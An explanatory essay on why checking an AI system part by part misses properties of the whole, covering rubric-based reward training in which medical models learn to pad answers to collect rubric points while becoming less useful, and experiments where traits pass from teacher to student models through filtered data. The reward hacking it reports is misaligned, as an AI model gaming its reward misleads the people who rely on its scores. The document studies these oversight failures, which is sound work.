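# Properties that exist only in the whole, and why checking the parts of an AI system misses them

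## What it means for a property to belong only to the whole

Oversight of artificial intelligence means checking what an AI system produces, how it behaves and what its developers trained it on, so that people can find and correct faults. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, can take hundreds of steps in one session, and a training set can hold millions of examples, so overseers divide the material into parts. They score an answer against one written criterion at a time, screen training examples individually, or approve each of an agent's actions before it happens. They then combine the separate verdicts using a fixed rule, such as adding up the scores or flagging the whole if any part is flagged.

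*Element-wise oversight* checks parts separately and combines the verdicts by a fixed rule, called the *aggregation*. It can miss *whole-level properties*, which are traits, harms and capabilities that belong to a combination of parts and that no single part shows, much as two medicines can each be safe alone but dangerous together. There are at least three kinds of whole-level property, and a better aggregation rule can be enough to find one kind but no help in finding another.

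### Why overseers check parts

People check an AI system's work part by part mostly because it takes little effort. Each part is short, so a small model or a hurried person can judge it, and a thousand judges can work at once. The result is also easy to audit, since anyone with the verdicts and the formula can recompute the total. A failed check shows where to start repairs, such as at criterion seven or step thirty-one. These advantages have led developers to train models on such checks, using rubrics (lists of weighted criteria) to supply the reward.

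Programmers are used to thinking about systems part by part. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer that much of computer science aims to build modular systems, whose parts engineers can change one at a time with predictable effects. Many classic algorithms split a problem into pieces, solve each piece and combine the answers.

Testing only the finished system can make a failure hard to fix. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine a mental health chatbot that a company offers its staff. An employee writes that she feels overwhelmed. A database supplies her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, a language model writes a therapeutic reply, and a passing remark ends up as a formal report. Someone who tests only the finished product learns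 that the report was unwarranted but not which component to fix, while someone who tests the components separately may find each of them doing a defensible job. Neumann and Singh want auditors to study how the components interact, in addition to testing the model.

### Accumulation, interaction, distribution

Suppose an overseer suspects that a model has some bad trait and gives this a 1 in 1,000 chance. She reads 50 of the model's outputs, and each contains a detail that is 1.2 times more likely if the model has the trait than if it doesn't. One such detail raises her estimate to only about 1.2 in 1,000, which nobody would act on. But if the details are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, and 1.2⁵⁰ is about 9,100, so all 50 together raise her estimate to roughly 90 percent.

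This is an *accumulating property*. Each part carries a little evidence of it, and adding up that evidence reveals it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, to which each item contributes 0.18 (the natural logarithm of 1.2) and fifty items contribute 9.1. Minsky and Papert (1967) noted in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* that the Bayesian way to use independent evidence leads to this form, a weighted sum that the judge compares with a threshold. Element-wise oversight can therefore find the trait, provided the checker records faint evidence and sums it. A rule that flags individual items above a threshold finds nothing here, because no item comes near a sensible threshold. Lowering the threshold doesn't fix this, because false alarms then grow with the number of parts.

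The result of that calculation depends heavily on the items being independent. If the 50 items are five items in ten copies each, the correct ratio is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, which is too weak to make a case. The overseer also has to count the outputs with ratios below 1, which are evidence against the suspicion, and not just the suspicious ones.

In some cases, adding up the parts doesn't work at all. Suppose two fair coin flips set two bits, A and B, and the outcome is harmful exactly when the bits differ. Logicians call this function *exclusive-or*. The chance of harm is one half. Learning that A is 1 doesn't change that chance, because the outcome then depends on B, which is still a coin flip. The same is true if A is 0, or if we learn B instead of A. The two bits together therefore determine whether the outcome is harmful, even though neither bit alone carries any information about it.

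If two inspectors each see only one of the bits and estimate the probability of harm, the correct estimate is 50 percent, whatever the bit's value. The pair of verdicts is therefore the same in all four possible cases, and no rule based only on those verdicts can separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones. Harmfulness in this example is an *interaction property*.

The inspectors could skip the verdicts and pass on the bits themselves, and a recipient of both could compare them. But then the recipient is doing the oversight, and is looking at the whole. Even the raw bits aren't enough if the recipient only adds them, with weights, and checks the sum against a threshold. Suppose there were weights *a* and *b* and a threshold *t* such that the weighted sum exceeded *t* in exactly the harmful cases. When both bits are 0, the sum is 0 and the case is harmless, so *t* is at least 0. When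 only one bit is 1, the case is harmful, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*. Then *a* + *b* > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so the rule would classify the case where both bits are 1 as harmful, although it is harmless.

Two recent proofs about AI agents show this to different degrees. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, considers a forbidden capability that requires two other capabilities. If two agents each hold a different one, neither can reach the forbidden capability alone, but together they can, so certifying each agent separately doesn't guarantee that the pair is safe. Spera grants that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied this sort of privilege escalation for decades. The case is also milder than exclusive-or, because each agent visibly holds one of the two required capabilities, and an overseer who counted them across both agents would catch the danger when the total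 reached two. A yes-or-no verdict on each agent misses it because the verdict discards that partial information. Spera found joint requirements of this form in 42.6 percent of 900 records, taken from public benchmarks, of AI systems using several tools. These are ordinary dependencies between tools, so the figure shows that the structure is common but doesn't measure harm.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives an example that matches exclusive-or almost exactly. It involves agents α₁ and α₂ from one family and β₁ and β₂ from another. Mixed pairs (α₁ with β₂, α₂ with β₁) are safe on every input, while matched pairs (α₁ with β₁, α₂ with β₂) are unsafe. A regulator might want a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both agents are on it. No such list can exist, because approving the two mixed pairs requires listing all four agents, which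 also approves the matched pairs. A single monitor that read every agent's context could do better, but the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety procedures.

The third kind, a *distribution property*, belongs to a set of outputs or decisions. Suppose five people each ask a model to name a new café, and all five get the same good name. A grader who marks each answer separately would pass all five, and would give the same marks to five different good names. The repetition may be a fault, but the grader can't see it in any single answer.

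Whether five identical answers are a fault depends on how much variety to expect. If ten names were equally good and each answer picked one at random, all five would match once in 10,000 tries. If nine people in ten would give the same reply to the question, five copies of that reply would turn up 59 percent of the time and would be no cause for concern. So the overseer needs a baseline for the expected variety as well as a sample of outputs. Unequal treatment must also be judged across cases, because every refused loan may be defensible on its own file while the refusal rates of two groups differ for no good reason. Computer scientists use the term *hyperproperty* for a requirement on a set of program runs that nobody can test by looking at one run at a time.

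What counts as a part, though, is a choice. Neumann and Singh give the example of a content-moderation service, which is one component to an outside auditor and a string of components to the company that runs it. If single bits carry no information, an overseer can treat each pair of bits as one unit, and exclusive-or can then be checked unit by unit. Comparing answers two at a time likewise shows whether they are alike. But larger units can require far more checks. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triplets and about 2.1 million groups of five. Widening the unit works as long as the interaction involves few items and the overseer has some idea how many.

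### What adding up can compute

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) shows mathematically how wide the unit has to be for simple geometric properties. The book studies a machine that decides in two stages whether a picture has some property. First, many small tests, each of which depends on only a few points of the picture, return 1 or 0. The machine then compares a weighted sum of the results with a threshold. This is element-wise oversight with a sum as the aggregation. The *order* of a property is the smallest number *k* for which tests of at most *k* points each are enough to decide it. For example, exclusive-or has order 2.

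Some properties that look global have low order. A figure is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. We can test this by checking every set of three points on a line. The figure is convex unless some set has its outer two points in the figure and its middle point outside. Each check uses only three points, so order 3 is enough for a picture of any size.

No fixed order suffices for connectedness, the property of being all in one piece, though it sounds no harder. *Perceptrons* begins with the simplest aggregation, where the machine accepts a figure only if every test passes. The figure could be two long parallel bars with more than *k* places between them where a bridge could go. Without a bridge, the figure is in two pieces, so at least one test must reject it. That test depends on at most *k* points, so it misses at least one of the bridge places. Adding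 a bridge there connects the figure but changes none of the points the test covers, so the test still rejects it.

Weighting the tests doesn't help. Minsky and Papert next take tests that each cover a small region, and a long figure whose two ends lie several regions apart. The figure starts in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins them, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces. No test covers both ends, so the two changes add to the total separately. As in the exclusive-or argument, if each change alone lifts the total over the threshold, both together lift it further, and the machine accepts a broken figure as whole.

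Parity, whether the number of black points is odd, is harder still, because it needs a single test that covers every point in the picture. The proof in Minsky and Papert's 1967 paper starts from the fact that parity treats every point alike, so one can average the weights until the total depends only on how many points are black. The total is then a polynomial in that number, with degree at most the size of the largest test. As the number of black points rises from 0 to *n*, the right answer flips at every step, so the polynomial has to change sign *n* times, which requires degree at least *n*.

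A less famous result from the same paper bears more directly on scoring. Suppose a picture is divided into regions A, B and C of equal size. Weighted counting can decide whether A has more black points than C, and whether B has more than C, so each question has order 1. But the order needed to decide whether both are true grows without limit as the regions grow. Two scores with separate pass marks could decide this, while a single total built from small tests could not.

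None of these properties is hard to compute in itself. A clerk can find the parity with one bit of memory by going through the points in sequence and flipping a switch at each black one. For connectedness, Minsky and Papert describe a procedure that traces boundaries and uses little more than 2 log₂ *n* squares of memory tape for a picture of *n* points, or about 40 for a million points. Unlike the clerk, the summing machine cannot carry a result from one part to the next.

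These theorems cover only small tests combined in a single weighted sum, though many people wrongly took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. A network with more layers can compute exclusive-or, and the book's results don't limit a language model that reads an entire transcript before it answers. They do apply to an overseer who chooses to judge small parts separately and adds up the results.

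### Accidents with no broken part

Engineers met the same problem in physical systems. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes an accident at a batch chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the software should leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, and the software did as specified. It happened to have just added the catalyst and only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air, even though every component, including the software, had worked as specified.

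Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, distinguishes reliability from safety and writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that "Safety is a system property, not a component property". Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over time under given conditions, and an engineer can measure it for a single valve on a bench. Leveson calls statements about a valve's safety "meaningless" without knowledge of the plant around it, because a valve that is safe in one plant may be dangerous in another.

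Another example in the book is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded, which was expected. The software interpreted the signal as touchdown, as specified, and shut off the engines while the lander was still above the surface. The pattern also applies to people's decisions. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge and killed 193 people, those responsible for ship design, harbour design, scheduling and crewing had each made reasonable decisions on the information they had, unaware of how those decisions would combine.

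These accidents arguably did have a faulty part, the specification. "Freeze everything when there is a fault" was a bad instruction for a reactor that might have just received its catalyst, but nobody could have discovered that without studying the software and the reactor together. Leveson concludes that methods which work upwards from the ways each component might fail are the wrong tool for analysing safety. The accidents don't fully support that conclusion. They prove that flawless parts can form a lethal system, but not how often this happens compared with component failures, which checks on components do catch.

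### Emergent abilities are a different matter

Leveson calls safety an "emergent" property, but that word can cause confusion in AI. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found that people writing about language models mostly use it for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. The standard example is three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

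Researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. CSET recounts that a Stanford group argued in 2023 that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that accuracy on individual digits improves smoothly. For example, a model that gets each digit of a three-digit answer right half the time, independently, would get the whole answer right 12.5 percent of the time. If its accuracy per digit rose to 90 percent, it would get 73 percent of whole answers right.

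That argument is about whether anyone could have predicted the next model in a series of models of different sizes. A whole-level property concerns one object at one size, and how inspecting its parts separately differs from inspecting them together. It also doesn't have to meet the stricter standard that Krakauer and colleagues take from complexity science, where emergence requires a new and simpler description of the system, as when fluid dynamics describes water without tracking molecules. The two random bits have no simpler description, and the harm is no surprise, because anyone who has both bits and knows the rule can work it out at once.

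## Rubric grading: answers that score higher and help less

Rubric grading is a clear example of element-wise oversight. A language model, called the judge model, grades each answer on every criterion in the rubric. Developers use the total to train models on questions where no program can check the answer, such as requests for medical advice. In two sets of experiments from 2026, this training raised medical models' rubric scores but made their answers worse by other measures. Two possible explanations call for different repairs. The rubrics may have left out things that matter, such as brevity, or they may have covered the right things, but adding up the scores let minor points make up for a missing vital one.

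### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the standard method. For each training question, a language model reads a reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each of which makes sense without the others. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

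*R* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here *s* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues call this *explicit aggregation*. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a likely mistake, which they call pitfalls, had a weight of 0.9.

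One of their rubrics is for grading answers to the question of how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. It has two essential criteria (apply the right formula, and recommend about 150 milliequivalents), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. An answer that met every criterion except the recommended dose would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, without answering the question.

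In these experiments, the model writes a batch of 16 answers to each question during training. The training algorithm subtracts the batch's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes the model more likely to produce the above-average answers and less likely to produce the rest. So how the formula ranks answers within a batch matters more than how high any of them scores.

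The alternative is *implicit aggregation*, in which the judge receives the whole list with its labels, reads the answer and returns one score from 1 to 10. Developers don't have to choose numerical weights, but they can't recompute the score from its parts. Gunjal and colleagues trained models both ways and got the best results overall from implicit aggregation. They say fixed weighted sums "can be brittle", but leave the choice to developers because a sum is easier to interpret. Rubrics clearly helped in these experiments. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with implicit aggregation scored up to 31 percent higher than one trained with a judge that gave 1-to-10 scores without a rubric.

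A criterion's weight in the formula can also differ from its actual influence on the score. Some developers replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number for the judge's confidence. If that number rises by 20 when an answer meets one criterion and by 2 when it meets another, the first has ten times the influence at the same nominal weight. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found that such differences are common and that simply evening them out made rankings less accurate. However, they define the correct ranking by the number of criteria met, which assumes that any criterion can stand in for any other.

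### How criteria offset one another

Suppose a rubric for a medical question has ten equally weighted criteria. Five concern urgency, including an emergency referral (an instruction to go to hospital now), and five concern background and self-care. Answer A meets only the five urgency criteria. Answer B meets eight criteria but misses the emergency referral and one of the background and self-care criteria.

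| | Group one | Group two | Reward from the sum | Reward if a group counts only in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 4 of 5, no referral | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0 |

The sum puts B well ahead, and training on it would make the model write more answers like B. If a group counts only when the answer meets every criterion in it, the same ten verdicts on each answer put B behind, and training would make the model write fewer answers like B.

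Giving the referral more weight could also put A ahead. If the referral weighs *w* and each other item weighs 1, A scores 4 + *w* and B still scores 8, so *w* must exceed 4. Tripling the referral's weight would not be enough, and a longer rubric could raise the weight needed because it offers more minor points to collect.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that a sum can give the same reward to answers that meet different criteria. In the ten-criterion rubric, 45 combinations of met and unmet criteria score 0.8, and nine of them lack the referral. They instead estimate an answer's quality with a statistical model from exam design, which gives more weight to criteria that better separate good answers from bad ones. This improves the weights, but meeting some criteria can still make up for failing others.

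Other developers give certain criteria a veto. *CARE* (2026) describes a reward that drops to zero if an answer fails any criterion designed to catch *reward hacking*, which means earning reward without doing the job well. Otherwise it equals the weighted sum. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions about images, and object that a weighted sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory". Their reward drops to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Their models beat those trained on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. But they also changed the judging and the scaling of scores, so we can't credit the gain to the veto.

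Vetoes and groups can both work from separate verdicts, so they are still element-wise oversight. A missing referral shows up in one verdict, and a better aggregation rule is enough to make it count. But when a referral comes after two pages of other advice, the answer still passes the criterion "recommends emergency care", and every addition may be correct. This fault is an interaction property, so a better aggregation rule wouldn't reveal it.

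### What a more accurate judge can fix

A model can earn undeserved rubric points because the judge misapplies a criterion or, even when the judge makes no mistakes, because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to distinguish these two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the results but took no part in training. On medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of criteria and the strong judge on 92 percent.

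To measure the judge's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria for which the model had newly begun to get credit, every 25 training steps, and measured the share of this credit that all three panel members rejected. The share rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weak judge in medicine, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong judge. The most common error, 36 percent of the total, was giving credit to an answer that met only some parts of a criterion that asked for several things. This is a problem for the grouped rule, which asks a judge to confirm that several things are all true at once.

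Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw a similar drift in *Rubric Dropout*. On a hard subset of HealthBench, their training judge's score kept rising, to 72 percent, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31 percent and then fell. They reduced the fall by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a model couldn't keep relying on the same shortcuts. In the science domain, dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4. They still summed the remaining criteria, so the result concerns shortcuts and judging errors but doesn't test offsetting.

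Mahmoud and colleagues tested the rubric itself by comparing answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against answers from the same model before rubric training. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. A weak judge can't explain the reversal, because the same three panel models judged both times. Both comparisons produced a majority winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't.

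The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model improved only on completeness. To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by type. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, accounted for 90.2 percent of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content for 8.6 percent. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the model met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria it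 met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. They also contained more false claims, apparently because they contained more claims overall. When an answer met more inclusion criteria, the proportion of its claims that were false hardly changed.

Such a rubric would plausibly reward padding, because its writers can list thirty facts that belong in an answer but not every way an answer could be misleading or tedious. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't change the rubrics and train again, so they have only a correlation and a plausible mechanism. They also trained only once in each setting, and all the judges were models.

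The wording of the judges' instructions is another weakness. The prompt without the rubric told judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it closely matches how the trained model's answers went wrong, so some of the 78.4 percent may come from the instruction.

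Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The smaller fall in this rating must come from the questions, because the model had trained on the original rubrics in both cases and the judges who gave the rating saw no rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the weaker effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5 percent of their weight to avoidance, but those rubrics can't have affected this rating.

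### The same criteria under different rules

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal and traces it to adding up the criterion scores. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical rubrics of about 30 criteria each, then measured two scores on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on each question's detailed criteria, a weighted sum much like the training reward. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria test whether the answer gets the decision right for the person asking, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had not supplied the training rewards, graded both.

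Training on the plain sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In repeat runs, most of the drop in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 training steps. One test user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

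The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, which is within the noise, since paraphrasing alone moved it by 1.1. Replacing an answer's key recommendation with a mention of one more relevant test or disease could therefore raise its score.

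They then trained new models on the same criteria, changing only how the verdicts turn into a reward. One variant grouped the criteria without rewording them and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Another used implicit aggregation, with a single score for the whole list. A third, their proposed method, rewrote each group as a paragraph ending with a *failure clause*, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit regardless of the rest of the answer. For comparison, they also kept the plain sum and changed the answers' length or the criteria's weights.

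| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Plain sum, tighter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
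| Plain sum, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the single score recovered nearly 40 percent. Both also achieved higher coverage than the plain sum, even though coverage is itself a weighted sum. So training directly on a sum was not the best way to raise that sum on new questions.

Length alone doesn't account for the damage. The tighter limit made answers 42 percent shorter and barely helped, while the grouped variants produced longer answers that scored better. The test of weights is less conclusive. The researchers tripled the weight of the criteria they had tagged as critical, removed the weight from duplicates and formatting, and put a small penalty on needless tests. That wasn't enough, and neither was tripling the referral's weight in the ten-criterion example. The researchers didn't try a much larger weight,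 which would work more like a veto.

The mathematics of grouping helps explain the improvement. Under the plain sum in the ten-criterion example, a model that becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet a criterion gains 0.01 in expected reward, whether the criterion is hard or trivial. Under the grouped rule, the gain is larger when the model is more likely to meet the other four criteria in the group. If it meets each of them half the time, independently, the same increase is worth about 0.003. If it meets each of them 95 percent of the time, the increase is worth about 0.04.

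The edited answers fit this account only in part. With the criteria in groups, naming an item no longer raised the score, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 0.8 points. This is probably because the untrained model's answers already failed most groups, and an answer can't lose more credit in a group it has already failed. So grouping seems to help mainly by removing the reward for scattered mentions. It does less to penalize leaving out the vital recommendation than the example of answers A and B suggests.

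The strict all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem to matter much either. A variant of the rewritten groups that gave partial credit in four grades scored 36.3 for appropriateness, practically the same as the strict version, so the researchers don't claim that the strict rule is better. In all the successful variants, no criterion earns points entirely on its own.

None of these variants brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1. A penalty for drifting away from the original model came close, but then the model learned little. With the plain sum and the strongest penalty tested, appropriateness was 49.3 and coverage only 28.4. Appropriateness reached 66.3 with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model imitates ready-made answers, each chosen as the highest-scoring of six samples under the rubric. Using a rubric to choose good answers is evidently less harmful than training a model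 to raise its score over hundreds of steps, though the source of the answers may also have helped.

The size of the loss depends on the judge. A more lenient model from the same family as the training judge gave the untrained model 78.0, the plain sum 69.8 and the single-score variant 77.8, so the single-score variant recovered almost all of the loss. GPT-5.6-luna, from a third family, gave much lower scores (33.7, 14.4 and 21.6) but ranked the three in the same order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a standard measure, against 0.65 for the average physician. Its agreement was lower on the criteria about complex responses, at 0.45 against 0.57, so the exact figures for these long answers should be read with some caution.

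### Why writing improved and science is less clear

The researchers also trained models for science, general dialogue and writing, and scored them on four general criteria, such as whether the answer deals with the main request first and avoids repetition. Plain-sum training lowered appropriateness on these criteria by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Two judge models that compared answers without a rubric also preferred the trained writing model in almost every decided case. The researchers can't explain this, although they suggest that writing models may work new material into the text instead of tacking it on.

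Results in dialogue were similar to those in medicine. In one set of runs, appropriateness fell from 45.6 to 38.2 with the plain sum, and grouping the same criteria brought it back to 45.9. In science, grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered only 2.6 points in the run that tested it, and a single score for the whole list recovered between 0.5 and 3.2. Only the rewritten groups made a large difference, 7.5 points on average. Rewriting the criteria one by one, without grouping them, gained about 2 points, so neither rewriting nor grouping was enough on its own.

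The science rubrics had 7.5 criteria per question instead of about 30, often required a derivation, and already included penalties. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 edited answers. Correct but unrequested material still earned 10.8 points, so models could gain by adding substance even if the answer became less focused. The researchers think a judge struggles to check several demanding criteria together, which fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that judges often give full credit when an answer meets only half of a compound requirement.

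The science answers may not have gotten worse, since the two judges disagreed when they compared answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the plain-sum model over the untrained one in 262 of 300 pairs, whereas GPT-5.6-luna picked the untrained model in 90 percent of the pairs it decided. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges evidently weighted completeness differently.

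For some tasks, the user wants breadth. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that scores answers to scholarly questions by how much of the relevant literature they cover, the plain sum beat the rewritten groups by 62.9 to 61.1. In a survey, including one method may make up for leaving out another, but including advice on fluids does not make up for leaving out the emergency referral. A sum treats the two cases alike unless someone has specified which criteria are indispensable.

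### Missing criteria or a bad sum

An answer that meets every criterion gets full marks whether the verdicts are combined by a sum, a grouped rule or a veto. If that answer is still bad, the rubric needs a new criterion or a sharper version of an existing one. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one model to write answers that pass the whole rubric but contain a serious defect, and another to repair the rubric so that it catches the defect. In one of their examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the capital. They used a plain sum with equal weights throughout, and the repaired rubrics gave the best training results in 13 of 15 settings, so better criteria can improve training without a change in aggregation.

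*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also kept the weighted sum, and had a language model write criteria from five points of view, including those of a user, a subject expert and an educator. For a request to analyse every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange, the usual rubric rewards listing all the companies, while theirs rewards admitting that the task is impractical. Their method scored 3.4 points higher on the hard subset of HealthBench than the best rubric from a single viewpoint. But HealthBench also adds up criteria, so the gain could reflect a rise in coverage, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found alongside a fall in appropriateness.

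Adding warnings about pitfalls to a rubric doesn't always help. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 percent. They suspect that these criteria, which a language model had written, were too vague to catch the mistakes the trained model made.

The main evidence against adding up the criterion scores is the medical variant that grouped the criteria without changing their wording. Its rubric had the same gaps as the plain one, so missing criteria can't explain why appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.9. The variant with one score for the whole list did slightly better but is weaker evidence, because its judge may have filled gaps in the rubric. A judge that reads the whole answer and picks a number may mark it down for rambling even though no criterion mentions it.

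Mahmoud and colleagues' results are compatible with both explanations. Their trained model still met less than half of the rubric by weight, so it had plenty of room to offset important failures with easy points. They never varied the aggregation, so they can't say how much of the damage it caused. The two faults may well make each other worse, since a rubric that consists mostly of things to include also offers many easy points.

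The most telling evidence is in an appendix to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which keeps the plain sum but adds one criterion to every rubric. The criterion requires the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the criteria did. With the rewritten groups, the same addition raised it from 36.8 to 43.1. The new criterion and the new grouping gained 8.2 and 10.8 points separately and 17.1 together. If they fixed the same fault, combining them would add little to the gain from either one alone, so they seem to fix largely different faults.

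This is only a rough test of the missing-criteria explanation, though. The added criterion asks for nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria that measure success, so the researchers don't count it as part of their method. It also carried a lot of weight, as much as 6 to 15 criteria in a rubric of thirty equal ones. And it mainly penalised length. The training judge failed 54 percent of the untrained model's answers on this criterion. That rose to 82 percent when the researchers added rubric terms to the answers, but only to 57 percent when they deleted the key sentence.

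Even with both repairs, appropriateness was 11 points short of the untrained model's. One reason may be that the reward still adds up the groups' scores. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the researchers' method turned 32 criteria into four groups with a total weight of 233. The group for recognising the emergency had a weight of 59, so an answer that failed it could still earn 75 percent of the reward. The researchers also tried merging all the criteria into a single group, so that passing one could not make up for failing another. Appropriateness was 36.9, no better than with several groups, and coverage fell to 33.5. In about two thirds of the batches, every answer got the same reward, so the training algorithm had nothing to learn from.

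## Training data: traits and knowledge that no single example contains

Developers check training data much as they grade answers, one item at a time. To adapt a model to a new task or style, they *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with good replies. Another model, called the *teacher*, often writes the replies because that costs less than paying people. The model trained on them is the *student*. Before training starts, developers run the examples through a filter, such as a list of forbidden words or a judge model that reads each example and discards the bad ones.

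Such a filter catches a reply with instructions for building a weapon, because the harmful content is in the reply itself. It misses a trait that passes from teacher to student through examples that are all acceptable, or a deleted fact that the student can infer from hints in the remaining examples. Experiments have produced both effects, though mostly with harmless traits and facts. The transfer of traits also depends heavily on how developers train the student.

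### Owls in the numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student model can acquire a trait from its teacher's outputs even when those outputs have nothing to do with the trait, and gave the details in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). In the main experiment, they told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

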